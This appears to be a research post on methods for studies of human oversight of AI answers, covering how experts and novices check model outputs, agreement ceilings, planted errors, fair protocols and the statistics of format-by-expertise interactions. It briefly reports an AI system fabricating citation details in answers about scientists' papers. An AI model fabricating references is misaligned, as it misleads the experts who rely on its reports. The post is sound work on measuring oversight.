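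Selection distorts the non-experts' score in the opposite direction. At most one of the three could be right on any Diamond question, so the original non-experts cannot have scored above 33% on the set. If each of them had a 34% chance of being right on every question in the full set, keeping only the questions that most of them missed would alone lower their score to about 20%. New people of the same ability should score between 20% and 34%, depending on how much of the original failure was bad luck.

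Xu and colleagues' participants scored 38.3%, slightly above that range. This is surprising because the original non-experts were highly educated and spent 37 minutes on a question. The new participants were online workers with experience evaluating AI. They answered an average of 18 questions of various kinds in 53 minutes, or about three minutes each.

Chatbot use may explain the higher score. Participants could use the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, while the original non-experts could not use AI assistants. GPT-5-mini, the model in the study, answered 68.2% of the same questions correctly. Participants who guessed on 70% of the questions and used answers from an equally accurate chatbot on the other 30% would have scored about 38%.

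The order of the options may also have raised scores. The correct answer was always Option 1, because GPQA Diamond stores it in the first column and nobody shuffled the options. Xu and colleagues think this probably made little difference. But if people who were guessing picked the first option 35% of the time instead of 25%, their score would rise by ten percentage points.

The questions also differed slightly. Xu and colleagues left out those with complicated formatting, which left 146, and the 38.3% comes from 88 of these. Chance alone could also have moved the result by six percentage points or more in either direction. The result therefore doesn't show that members of the public are now better at graduate-level science than PhD students from other fields.

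The gap between OpenAI's experts and these participants on Diamond is 31 points, about the same as the gap between the original groups on all 546 questions. The original groups' scores on Diamond give a gap of at least 48 points. The match between the first two gaps is partly luck, since the two newer groups worked under different conditions, but it suggests that selection accounts for much of the original groups' larger gap on Diamond. A format that raised these participants' accuracy by 12 points would close 38% of the gap to OpenAI's experts, but only 28% of the gap to the original experts.

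### When the model beats the experts

The best models now score far above both expert scores, so the set no longer suits sandwiching. The top model on Vals AI's September 2026 list answered 189 of the 198 questions correctly (about 95%), and Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

The share of the gap closed also stops measuring oversight. A novice who accepted every answer from the leading model would score about 95%. Starting from 38.3%, with OpenAI's experts as the ceiling, this novice would close about 180% of the gap without checking anything. A format that only persuaded people to trust the model would therefore appear highly successful. Researchers should at least report the model's score alone, as Xu and colleagues did, because if a person working with the model does no better than the model alone, the person's effort has added nothing.

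Experts also become a poor source of answers when the model is more accurate than they are. Suppose the model is right on 95% of 1,000 questions, an expert is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will be right and the expert wrong on 285 questions, while the expert will be right and the model wrong on only 35. When exactly one of them is right, it is the model almost 90% of the time. So an expert's disagreement alone is weak evidence that the model made a mistake, and researchers need to know why the expert disagrees.

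A person can often check a solution they could not have produced. A chemist who fails to work out the product of a long synthesis may still follow a model's solution and notice that the fourth step needs a reagent that the second step used up. OpenAI made a related point when it warned that o1's score did not make the model more capable than a PhD in every respect.

Researchers can also ask experts to look for planted errors, a task they can score without anyone having to outperform the model. The share of the gap closed is then meaningful again, provided the chemists do better than the historians at this task.

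Such a strong model made only nine mistakes in 198 questions, which is too few to test judges with, so planted errors are hard to avoid. Some of the nine may not be mistakes. According to LabIndex, the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid.

Experts can still miss errors under this approach. A chemist who finds no error in a solution has not shown that the solution is right, and the specialists who checked research reports for *DeepFact* missed many of the planted errors. Experts may also be unable to assess a step that uses a method they have never seen. Planted errors include only mistakes that somebody thought of. A strong model's own mistakes may be subtler, and a ceiling measured with planted errors would then be too high for the mistakes that matter most.

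TasteVal avoids some of these problems because a program scores the results, so nobody has to be better than the model at research to see that its solution performs better on the test data. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks on which the best possible result is far better than what the experts achieved. Expert performance on these tasks is therefore a useful reference point but not a ceiling, and a model can score 1.5 on a scale where the best expert scores 1.

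### When experts disagree about the right answer

Other tasks have no program or planted error that determines the right answer, so the only available labels are expert opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. On 92 pairs of proposals, all written by an AI model, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Interpreting this score requires knowing how often another researcher would agree with the same labels.

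Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. Each label comes from a single researcher who felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues used the two researchers who had rated each proposal but had not discussed it with the person behind the label. They drew each proposal's score from one of these two and counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. Excluding ties, these preferences matched the labels in 77% of 85 pairs. Baig and colleagues think this slightly underestimates agreement, because the two scores can come from different people and one person's 3 may be another's 4. The estimate is also imprecise, since the true rate could be from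 about 67% to 85% even if the pairs were unrelated. Many pairs share a proposal, which adds to the uncertainty.

Fable 5 is 10 points above guessing, and human agreement is 27 points above guessing, so the model has covered 37% of the gap. If the ceiling were perfect agreement, it would have covered only 20%. Human agreement seems the fairer ceiling, because no researcher can be expected to predict all of a colleague's preferences.

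The ceiling depends heavily on which pairs the test includes. When the researchers compared proposals written for the same prompt, their preferences before discussion matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion. Requiring a difference of at least two points raised it further. As with GPQA Diamond, the final set contains the clearer cases, and researchers would agree less often about an ordinary pair of proposals.

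Baig and colleagues selected pairs using one researcher's confidence and scores, then measured agreement with other researchers. This avoids the circular approach of using the same experts' answers to choose the questions and set the ceiling. Some bias may remain because they also examined which filters raised agreement.

More time might raise the ceiling. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge a group of five prompts with three proposals each, or six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* post doubted that the resources provided were enough to form a considered opinion.

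An agreement rate is also not an accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, each researcher picks it with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. By the same reasoning as for a judge and a faulty key,

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

If the researchers make mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 77% implies that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would match the labels about 87% of the time and be marked wrong on the other 13% despite being right. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than 87%. If neither proposal is better, the 77% measures only how similar the researchers' tastes are.

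Models can exceed a ceiling set by human agreement. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers trained models to predict which of two items a scientist had rated higher for novelty, feasibility or probability. Human agreement was 61%, and the trained models exceeded it. One scientist's ratings are partly idiosyncratic, so a model that has learned what scientists generally prefer can predict those ratings better than a single colleague can, even if it is no better at recognising good science.

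A study of novices could use the same kind of ceiling. If novices matched the labels in TASTE 60% of the time with bare proposals and 70% with highlighted evidence, the highlighted format would close 10 points of the 17-point gap between novices and other researchers, or 59%. With perfect agreement as the ceiling, the same improvement would close only 25% of the gap, because novices would also lose points on questions where the experts disagree.

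## Giving both groups the same checking task

A 17-point gap between novices and researchers on TASTE would show the value of research experience only if both groups had the same task. Novices with less time and no chance to discuss the proposals might do worse even if they knew as much as the researchers. Both groups need the same answers to judge, the same question about them, the same tools and time, and the same information about the AI. Identical treatment can still put one group at a disadvantage.

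### The same answers

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested image models that list the features behind each prediction, such as whether a patch of skin is scaly. Users could move a slider to mark a feature as present or absent and watch the prediction change. Twelve dermatology doctors and trainees used one such model to classify ten photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless growth. In a separate study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves.

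The sliders seemed to have opposite effects in the two studies. The dermatologists agreed with the model 78% of the time when they used the sliders and 82% when they did not. For the Blackjack players, agreement was 87% with the sliders and 77% without. (These figures count agreement with any prediction the model made, and moving a slider could produce a new one to agree with. Agreement with the model's first suggestion was 66% with the sliders and 82% without for the dermatologists, and 77% either way for the players.)

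Furby and colleagues suggest that expertise explains the difference. The dermatologists could treat the model as a second opinion, while players who were unsure may have followed it. This explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in too many other ways to confirm it. The skin model was right on about 70% of images, while the two Blackjack models were right 99% and 81% of the time in testing. Always following the better Blackjack model would work well, but a dermatologist who always followed the skin model would misdiagnose about three images in ten. Players also saw their score change as they won and lost. People in both studies chose when to use the sliders, so the dermatologists may have used them mainly on images where they already doubted the model.

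Giving both groups both tasks would have solved most of these problems. Laypeople could at least have attempted the skin images, because the researchers chose two conditions that look clearly different. If dermatologists followed the model as much as laypeople did in Blackjack but less on the skin images, expertise would be a likely explanation.

Giving both groups the same answers to check can still favour one group if some judges have seen the questions before. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues modified questions from specialist materials so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the exact wording. This stops novices from copying the answer, but a surgeon might still remember the original question from a textbook. Researchers should ask judges after each question whether they recognised it.

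### The same question

Judges who read the same answer may still assess different things. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used dietary advice or tutoring wrote criteria for AI replies to requests in their field. For a request about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted recommendations with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay participant wanted the reply to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. The experts generally wrote about facts and professional standards, while the lay participants cared more about plain language and layout.

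Suppose a neatly organised reply recommends a cereal with 30% of the daily value for sugar. Researchers ask whether this is a good answer, and the dietitian says no while the lay participant says yes. If dietitians wrote the answer key, the lay participant loses a point, partly for having a different idea of a good answer. Asking whether the reply contains a factual error would be fairer, as long as participants are told whether a missing warning counts as one. Researchers should also choose the criterion before anyone sees an AI answer. When Szymanski and colleagues let participants revise their criteria after reading three replies, both groups tended to add criteria about whatever those replies contained.

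Some researchers deliberately ask the two groups different questions. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians judged whether each of 150 AI replies to patients' questions was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. Laypeople then rated a selection of the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as validity and trustworthiness. They rated the low-accuracy replies about as highly as replies written by doctors, a worrying sign of overreliance. But the study does not measure how much better physicians are at checking, because a 4 for trustworthiness cannot be compared with a "maybe" for accuracy. A reply with one "yes" and three "maybes" could also count as low-accuracy, so trusting a low-accuracy reply was not always a clear mistake.

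Judges given the same question may still disagree about how much of the answer they should check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to write questions about their own papers and comment aloud on an AI system's answers. All ten noticed places where the system had misread a paper. Only one noticed made-up citation details, by chance, after seeing a mistake in their own name. When the researchers gave them a checklist that asked about such errors, eight found some. The checklist came after a first reading, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

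Experts may go straight to the content they know and ignore the references. A historian who cannot judge a chemistry answer might look up its references first. If the answer key counts a fabricated reference as an error, the historian could beat a chemist on that answer without knowing any chemistry. Researchers should tell both groups whether references count. A checklist would make the two groups' checking more similar, but it also helps the judges, so researchers who use one should give it to both groups in every format, unless the checklist is the format they are testing.

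### Two experiments with only novices

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier data, and the results suggested that people had often answered from their own knowledge. They then ran two experiments with questions that most participants could not answer alone. Experts helped write and check the material, but none served as judges.

In the first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They gave a first guess, talked to a chat model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting all of the model's direct answers would have given them 75%.

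The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may only have followed it. The overall score of 71% implies that participants also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly, so they lost more by doubting its correct answers than they gained by catching its mistakes.

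Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but there was no clear overall benefit. The arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison, so another experiment should confirm it. The participants who had not read the arguments gave slightly more accurate probabilities overall, probably because trusting this model usually led to the right answer.

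A group of lawyers could have shown whether the arguments also help people who know the subject. The arguments might help a lawyer spot the model's mistake, or they might make the lawyer doubt a correct first impression. The lawyers' accuracy on the legal questions would also have helped show whether 71% is close to the best a person could do. Since every participant answered questions from all four fields, lawyers and doctors could have served as novices in each other's fields under identical conditions. But the study would have needed more questions. Each person answered four questions, two of them legal, and saw one wrong model answer, so 100 lawyers would have seen only about 50 wrong answers to legal questions.

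The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions from similar fields. For each one, they read GPT-4's written answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. The lists made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would point a non-expert in a useful direction, so better lists might have helped.

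More troublingly, researching the model's answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since a wrong answer usually contains some true claims, and finding support for one can make the whole answer look right. For example, the historian who looks up how to calculate a percentage yield will find that ChatGPT did the division correctly, and may become more certain that the adipic acid report has no errors.

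The historian's mistake could also come from not knowing what to search for, and only testing experts could separate the two explanations. If online research also made surgeons more confident in wrong answers about surgery, lack of knowledge could not be the whole problem. If it made them less confident in those answers, it would seem to help people who know what to look for and mislead those who do not.

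Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. With so few people, the true average could be from about 64% to 82%, so it is unclear whether seeing the AI's answer raised or lowered scores. A study with experts should also include a group of experts who don't see an AI answer, because the answer might mislead experts too.

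### Search, time and pay

Whether to allow internet search depends on what the researchers want to know. A study that bans search measures what people can judge from memory. If search is allowed, the historian might find the four-to-one ratio, and the gap between the groups would probably shrink. Either choice is reasonable if the same rule applies to both groups.

Requiring everyone to search is less fair. A chemist who sees at once that the peroxide runs out gains nothing from another 20 minutes online, and might get bored or start to doubt a correct verdict. It is better to give both groups the same maximum time, let them stop early, and record how long they searched. Researchers should also provide the same reference books and journals, because a chemist may have subscriptions through work that the historian lacks. The chemist will still use them better, but that is part of the expertise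 the study is meant to measure.

Equal time limits can be unfair in the other direction. If the chemist needs two minutes and the historian needs 25, a test with a ten-minute limit measures speed as well as knowledge. GPQA's non-experts spent more than twice as long on each question as its experts, so a strict 15-minute limit for everyone would probably have widened the accuracy gap. One solution is to set a generous limit and collect provisional verdicts along the way, which shows how accurate each group is after five minutes and at the end.

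The freelancers' experiment also shows why both groups need the same instructions and incentives. It ran in two waves. In the first, people who finished their research early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking other claims. In the second, Recchia and colleagues dropped this requirement and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research lists lowered accuracy from 74% to 72% in the first wave, but did not lower it in the second. The second wave was smaller, so this difference may be due to chance. But if the first wave had consisted of novices and the second of experts, the researchers might have concluded that the lists harm only novices. Testing both groups at the same time, with the same instructions, avoids this problem.

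Equal effort matters more than equal pay, because an hourly rate that attracts students may not persuade a surgeon to take the task seriously. Researchers can pay the groups different rates and offer everyone an accuracy bonus worth the same percentage of their pay. They should also make sure that the people they recruit do the work themselves. The experiment with freelancers allowed substitutes, and at least one participant passed the task to someone else. In an expert group, the substitute might be a novice. The researchers did ask participants to record their screens, which also makes it easier to see whether anyone used a chatbot.

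### What judges believe about the AI

Experts and novices may start with different ideas about how reliable AI systems are, and researchers can change those ideas without meaning to. The clinicians who answered the Adversarial MedQA questions for Recchia and colleagues did not know at first that GPT-4 did badly on them, but from question 150 of 319 onwards, the researchers told them that it got only 20% right. The clinician who answered every question agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after. As a group, the other nine agreed with it 54% of the time both before and after.

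The warning may have made the first clinician more sceptical, but the researchers did not assign it at random. By question 150, that clinician had also had a lot of practice at finding the model's mistakes. The researchers classed more of the later questions as reliable, so those questions may have been easier. The clinician's improvement could instead explain the difference, since the researchers used the clinicians' own answers to decide which questions counted as reliable. The nine others each answered between 34 and 70 questions, so some may have done all their work before the warning or all of it afterwards.

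It is also unclear whether the first clinician really reacted differently from the others. The first clinician's change differs from theirs by about 12 points, but if the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −3 to 27 points. To learn whether a warning affects experts and novices differently, researchers would need to give it to a random half of each group.

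The same information about the AI can justify different responses from experts and novices. Suppose a model is right about 75% of two-option chemistry questions. A historian with no idea of the answer should accept whatever the model says. A chemist who is right 90% of the time should usually reject the model's answer when they disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the chemist will be right on 22.5% of all questions and only the model on 7.5%, so the model will be right in just a quarter of their disagreements.

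If the model is right 95% of the time instead, it is right in about two-thirds of the disagreements, and the chemist should usually accept its answer. The historian should accept the answer in both cases. Telling participants how accurate the model is can therefore change what the expert should do without changing what the novice should do. Researchers should tell both groups the model's true accuracy on the answers in the study, ask what accuracy they expected beforehand, and report the exact wording.

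Judges may also rate an answer differently if they know it came from an AI. Shekar and colleagues found that medical experts rated AI replies higher when they did not know the source. Laypeople trusted accurate AI replies more when told that the replies came from a doctor. If physicians knew which replies came from an AI and laypeople did not, the physicians might seem stricter because of the label rather than their medical knowledge.

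Researchers can hide the source from both groups by mixing AI answers with answers written by people. This worked well with the laypeople, who identified the source correctly 50% to 53% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Physicians might do better, because they know how colleagues write to patients. Asking all judges to guess the source at the end would show whether either group had worked it out. But telling everyone the source is simpler, and it is often more realistic because most people who check AI answers know that AI wrote them.

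### A protocol for one answer

The table shows how a chemist and a historian could both judge ChatGPT's reply about the report of an adipic acid synthesis with too little peroxide. It assumes 20 replies, half of them right. Under the instructions, a reply is wrong if it gives a wrong figure or treats an impossible result as sound, and judges should ignore layout, tone and missing references.

| Stage | What both judges do | What the researchers record |
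|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Guess how often an AI gets such questions right, then learn that an AI wrote all 20 replies and that half are right | The guess |
| Report alone, up to 5 minutes | Decide without searching whether the reported yield is sound | Unaided verdict and confidence |
| AI reply, up to 5 minutes | Read the reply in a randomly assigned format, still without searching | Probability that the reply is right |
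| Research, up to 20 minutes | Use the web, a calculator and a shared set of chemistry references, but no AI assistant, and stop whenever they like | Screen, time spent and new probability |
| Verdict | Accept or reject the reply and give a reason in one sentence | Whether the verdict is right and the reason mentions the peroxide |
| Last question | Say whether they had seen this report before | Answers to exclude in a second analysis |

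Suppose the historian puts the chance that the reply is correct at 60% after reading it and 85% after researching it, while the chemist's estimate falls from 10% to 5%. The screen recording could show whether the historian only confirmed the division or found the four-to-one ratio and failed to apply it. A format that points out the ratio might help in the first case, but in the second the historian would need one that shows how to use it.

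Each reply takes up to half an hour to check, so all 20 could take a chemist ten hours and cost $1,000 at GPQA's rate. If that is too expensive, using fewer replies is better than giving the chemists less time than the historians.

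## Testing whether a format helps both groups

In that protocol, the researchers randomly assign each judge to read ChatGPT's reply as either a bare answer or numbered steps. If enough chemists and historians take part, this two-by-two design produces four sets of verdicts, one for each combination of judge type and format. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Bare answer | Numbered steps | Gain |
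|---|---|---|---|
| Historians | 55% | 67% | 12 points |
| Chemists | 75% | 78% | 3 points |

The *interaction* is the format's effect on experts minus its effect on novices, here 3 − 12 = −9 percentage points. It is negative because the steps help the historians more. The average gain, 7.5 points, describes neither group well. If the steps helped the historians by 10 points and hurt the chemists by 10, the average would be zero, and researchers who pooled the groups would conclude that the format has no effect.

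### Researchers can randomise the format but not the expertise

Because judges are randomly assigned to see the steps or not, each of the two gains is a fair estimate of what the steps do for judges of that kind. But expertise is not randomly assigned, so the chemists may also be younger, more used to technical layouts or quicker to get bored, and any of these could explain why the steps help them less.

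*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) separates two questions that researchers often confuse. The first is whether an effect differs between groups, such as whether attending weekly religious services affects people born in Australia and people born in Egypt differently. Answering it doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's birthplace. The second is what two changes do together, such as attending services and becoming wealthier, which requires treating both as things that could be changed.

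A two-by-two study with chemists and historians answers the first kind of question. A company can use the results to decide whether to show numbered steps to its chemists, but not to conclude that historians would stop needing the steps if they learned chemistry.

Researchers can get closer to answering the second question in two ways. They can test both groups on both subjects and see whether the steps help each group less in its own subject. Or they can give a random half of the historians an afternoon's course on how to work out which ingredient runs out first. The course lets researchers randomly assign who gets the knowledge, although the historians who take it will still know much less chemistry than the chemists.

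### One format per judge, or both

Researchers can show each judge only one format, or both formats on different answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave each judge one of five formats. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each tutor and non-tutor both formats on different answers, and varied the order of the formats.

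Showing both is more precise because each judge serves as their own comparison. Suppose 12 chemists judge 20 replies each, and some are better judges than others, with a standard deviation of 10 points in their true accuracy. If six of them see each format, one group may happen to contain the better chemists, and the standard error of the format's effect is about 8 points. If all 12 see both formats, it is just under 6. The researchers would need about twice as many chemists to do as well with one format each. (This assumes that the steps help every chemist equally.)

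To show both formats fairly, researchers can split the 20 replies into sets A and B, with equal numbers of right and wrong replies in each. Half of the chemists see A as bare answers and B as steps, and the other half see the reverse. Within each half, some start with the steps and some with the bare answers. The historians follow the same plan. Every reply then appears in both formats within each group, so an unusually easy reply cannot favour either one.

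The drawback is that judges may carry over what they learned from one format to the other. Suppose the steps teach historians to compare the amounts of the ingredients. Historians who see the steps first then score 61% on the bare answers instead of 55%. Averaged over both orders, the historians' score on bare answers rises to 58%, and their gain from the steps appears to be 9 points instead of 12. The chemists already knew to compare the amounts, so their gain stays at 3. This shrinks the interaction from −9 to −6 points, only because the historians had more to learn.

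Researchers can test for this by analyzing only the first half of each session, before any judge has changed format. When experts are scarce, showing each judge both formats seems worth the risk, as long as the researchers report this test. If a format is meant to teach people how to check answers, showing each judge only one format is safer.

### The scale can decide the answer

Suppose a format raises novices' accuracy from 50% to 60% and experts' accuracy from 90% to 95%. Which group did it help more?

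| Scale | Novices | Experts | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 5 | Novices |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 0.75 | Experts |
| Share of mistakes removed | 20% | 50% | Experts |

The odds are the number of right verdicts for each wrong one. The novices' odds rise from 1 to 1.5 and the experts' from 9 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these odds, and the table shows how much they increase in each group.

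All three rows are correct, but they suit different questions. Percentage points show how many mistakes a format would prevent. In 1,000 judgements, this format prevents 100 mistakes by novices and 50 by experts. Someone who relies on experts may care more that it halves the experts' mistakes. Log-odds are useful for testing whether the format works about equally well in both groups, given that the experts had little room to improve. An expert at 90% can gain at most 10 points, but log-odds have no upper limit.

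The choice of effect measure can also decide whether a difference between groups is statistically significant. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) describes a trial of ultrasound scans for babies with suspected hip problems. Among babies whose doctors strongly suspected a problem, scans cut the share who received treatment from 97% to 68%. Among the others, the share fell from 32% to 28%. The effects differed significantly between the groups when measured in percentage points or as odds ratios (p < 0.001), but not when measured as the ratio of the two shares (p = 0.14).

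*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a primer for medical researchers, points out that if both the treatment and the grouping variable affect the outcome, the treatment's effect must differ between groups on at least one scale. This applies to any format that changes performance when experts start well ahead of novices. A researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the results can therefore often find an interaction or make one disappear.

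White and Elbourne advise choosing in advance the scale on which the effect is most likely to be equal in both groups, which depends on how the format works. In the example, experts' mistakes fall by half. If the format gives anyone who overlooked an error the same chance of noticing it, novices' mistakes should also fall by half, raising their accuracy from 50% to 75%. An equal change in log-odds would raise it to 68%, and an equal gain in percentage points would raise it to 55%. If novices mostly go wrong because they don't know the chemistry, and the format doesn't supply that knowledge, there is no reason to expect their mistakes to fall by half.

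Percentage points seem the best main scale for studies of answer checking, because these studies usually aim to decide which format to give to whom. Researchers should also publish all four accuracies so that readers can calculate the other scales. The choice of scale matters unless a format helps one group and hurts the other. If the experts had fallen from 90% to 85%, for example, every row of the table would show that the format hurt them. Such a result would also most clearly justify giving the two groups different formats.

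### Significant for novices but not for experts

Many researchers test the format in each group separately, but a significant gain among novices and a nonsignificant one among experts doesn't show that the format helps only novices. Suppose numbered steps improve accuracy by 12 points for historians (the novices) and 6 points for chemists (the experts), each with a standard error of 5. The historians' gain is significant (p = 0.02) and the chemists' is not (p = 0.23). The difference between the gains is 6 points with a standard error of about 7 (5 × √2), which gives p = 0.40, so the data are quite compatible with equal gains.

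Two p-values can be much further apart than this without showing that the effects differ. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers two identical experiments, one with p = 0.005 and the other with p = 0.2. Their estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the difference of 1.5 is only slightly larger than its own standard error of 1.4.

This mistake is common even in leading journals. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles and found 157 in which the researchers compared two effects and could have made the mistake. The researchers made it at least once in 79 of these and tested the difference correctly in the other 78. The mistake did not always lead to a wrong conclusion, since Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would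 have been significant in about a third of the 79 articles.

In studies of experts and novices, the mistake tends to make a format seem to help only novices, because experts are usually the smaller group and their results are less certain. Suppose the steps help both groups by exactly 12 points, but the standard error is 5 for the historians and 10 for the chemists. The p-values are again 0.02 and 0.23, so only the historians' improvement is statistically significant, because the researchers could not find more chemists.

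The way to test whether a format helps one group more than the other is to estimate the interaction between format and group and report its confidence interval. In a study by Chen and colleagues, non-tutors significantly outscored tutors with some AI formats but not without AI, yet the interaction between AI help and group was not significant (p = 0.34).

### How many judgements the comparison needs

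An interaction takes far more data to measure than an average effect. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. Suppose there are N judgements, half from each group and half with each format, and each has a standard deviation of σ. The average format effect compares two means of N/2 judgements, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

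The interaction combines four means of N/4 judgements, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The required number of judgements is therefore (2.8 × 4σ / interaction)².

For verdicts that are right about 72% of the time, σ is about 45 percentage points. The table shows what is needed to detect the interaction when the average gain is held at 10 points. The last column assumes 20 replies per judge, which would cost about $1,000 per chemist under the protocol above.

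| Historians' gain | Chemists' gain | Interaction | Judgements | Chemists needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 points | −20 points | 635 | 16 |
| 15 points | 5 points | −10 points | 2,540 | 64 |
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | −5 points | 10,160 | 254 |

Detecting the average gain of 10 points also takes 635 judgements, so the factor of 16 applies only to the last row, where the interaction is half the average effect. Some readers of Gelman's blog objected that interactions need not be that small, and Gelman agrees that the factor falls to four or even one when they are larger. Any of the three rows seems possible for formats. A study just large enough to detect the average effect will also be large enough to detect the interaction if the format does nothing for experts, but far too small if it helps them a little less than novices.

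In the low-power case, the study has only a 10% chance of finding a significant interaction. If it finds one, it will on average estimate the interaction at more than three times its true size, because only large overestimates can reach significance.

Published power calculations can understate how large an interaction must be for a study to detect it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people rely on AI advice, had 60 people in each of four conditions. It gives 5.93 points as the smallest detectable size for both an interaction and an effect within a single subgroup. The figure for an interaction should be about 8.4 points, because an interaction is the difference between two subgroup effects and its standard error is √2 times as large as theirs.

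### Few experts and few answers

Adding novices does little to make up for a shortage of experts. The interaction's squared standard error is 4σ² divided by the number of expert judgements, plus 4σ² divided by the number of novice judgements, so adding novices shrinks only the second term. If the experts are 12 chemists, the novices are historians, and each person judges 20 replies, the study has 240 expert judgements. The smallest interaction it then has an 80% chance of detecting is 23 points with 12 historians, 18 with 48, and 16 with 1,000.

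These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the judgements are independent. The steps may help some chemists much more than others, and a dozen chemists are a small sample of that variation. The 20 replies are also a sample. If the steps happen to suit the historians on these replies, recruiting more judges will make the estimate more precise for these replies but won't show whether the steps help historians on others.

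Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that having few items can limit a study's ability to detect an effect, however many people take part. They cite a field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. The limit is especially severe when each item appears in only one format. Suppose researchers show four replies as bare answers and four others as steps, and differences between replies account for 30% of the variation in scores. Under Judd and colleagues' formula, the researchers would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, even with an unlimited number of judges. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a study of brain-imaging experiments, notes that many researchers compare five items with five others, though most would distrust the same comparison between people.

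Showing every reply in both formats to both groups removes much of this problem. If one reply is easier for everyone, or the steps help everyone with it, the interaction does not change. But the steps may still favour historians on some replies and chemists on others.

If this varies between replies with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the steps' effect varies between judges with a standard deviation of 15, the smallest detectable interaction with 12 chemists, 48 historians and 20 replies rises from 18 points to 26. Wrong labels in the answer key would raise it further, because they shrink the measured effects.

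Spending money on more replies may therefore be better than spending it on more judges. The researchers could prepare 60 replies, divide them into three sets of 20, and give each set to a different third of the chemists and of the historians. If two experts label each reply and each takes half an hour, the extra 40 replies would cost about $4,000 at GPQA's rate, as much as hiring four more chemists as judges. Either option would reduce the smallest detectable interaction to about 24 points.

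Sample-size advice from other fields is hard to follow here. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people each responding to 40 words. A person can respond to 40 words in a few minutes, but a chemist could need 20 hours to check 40 replies under the protocol.

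### The statistical model

A *mixed-effects model* lets researchers estimate the interaction while allowing for differences between judges and between replies. For verdicts that are either right or wrong, it usually has the form

log-odds of a right verdict = b₀ + b₁ × format + b₂ × expertise + b₃ × format × expertise + judge + reply.

Format is coded −½ for a bare answer and +½ for steps, and expertise is coded −½ for a historian and +½ for a chemist. With this coding, b₁ is the average effect of the format across the two groups, b₂ is the chemists' average lead over the historians, and b₃ is the interaction. For the accuracies at the start of this section, b₃ would be about −0.34.

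Many researchers code the groups as 0 and 1 instead. The interaction stays the same, but b₁ becomes the format's effect on the group coded 0. A commenter on Gelman's post described a hospital study whose researchers misread such a coefficient. They concluded that leadership mattered in general, but their estimates showed an effect in small hospitals and roughly none in large ones.

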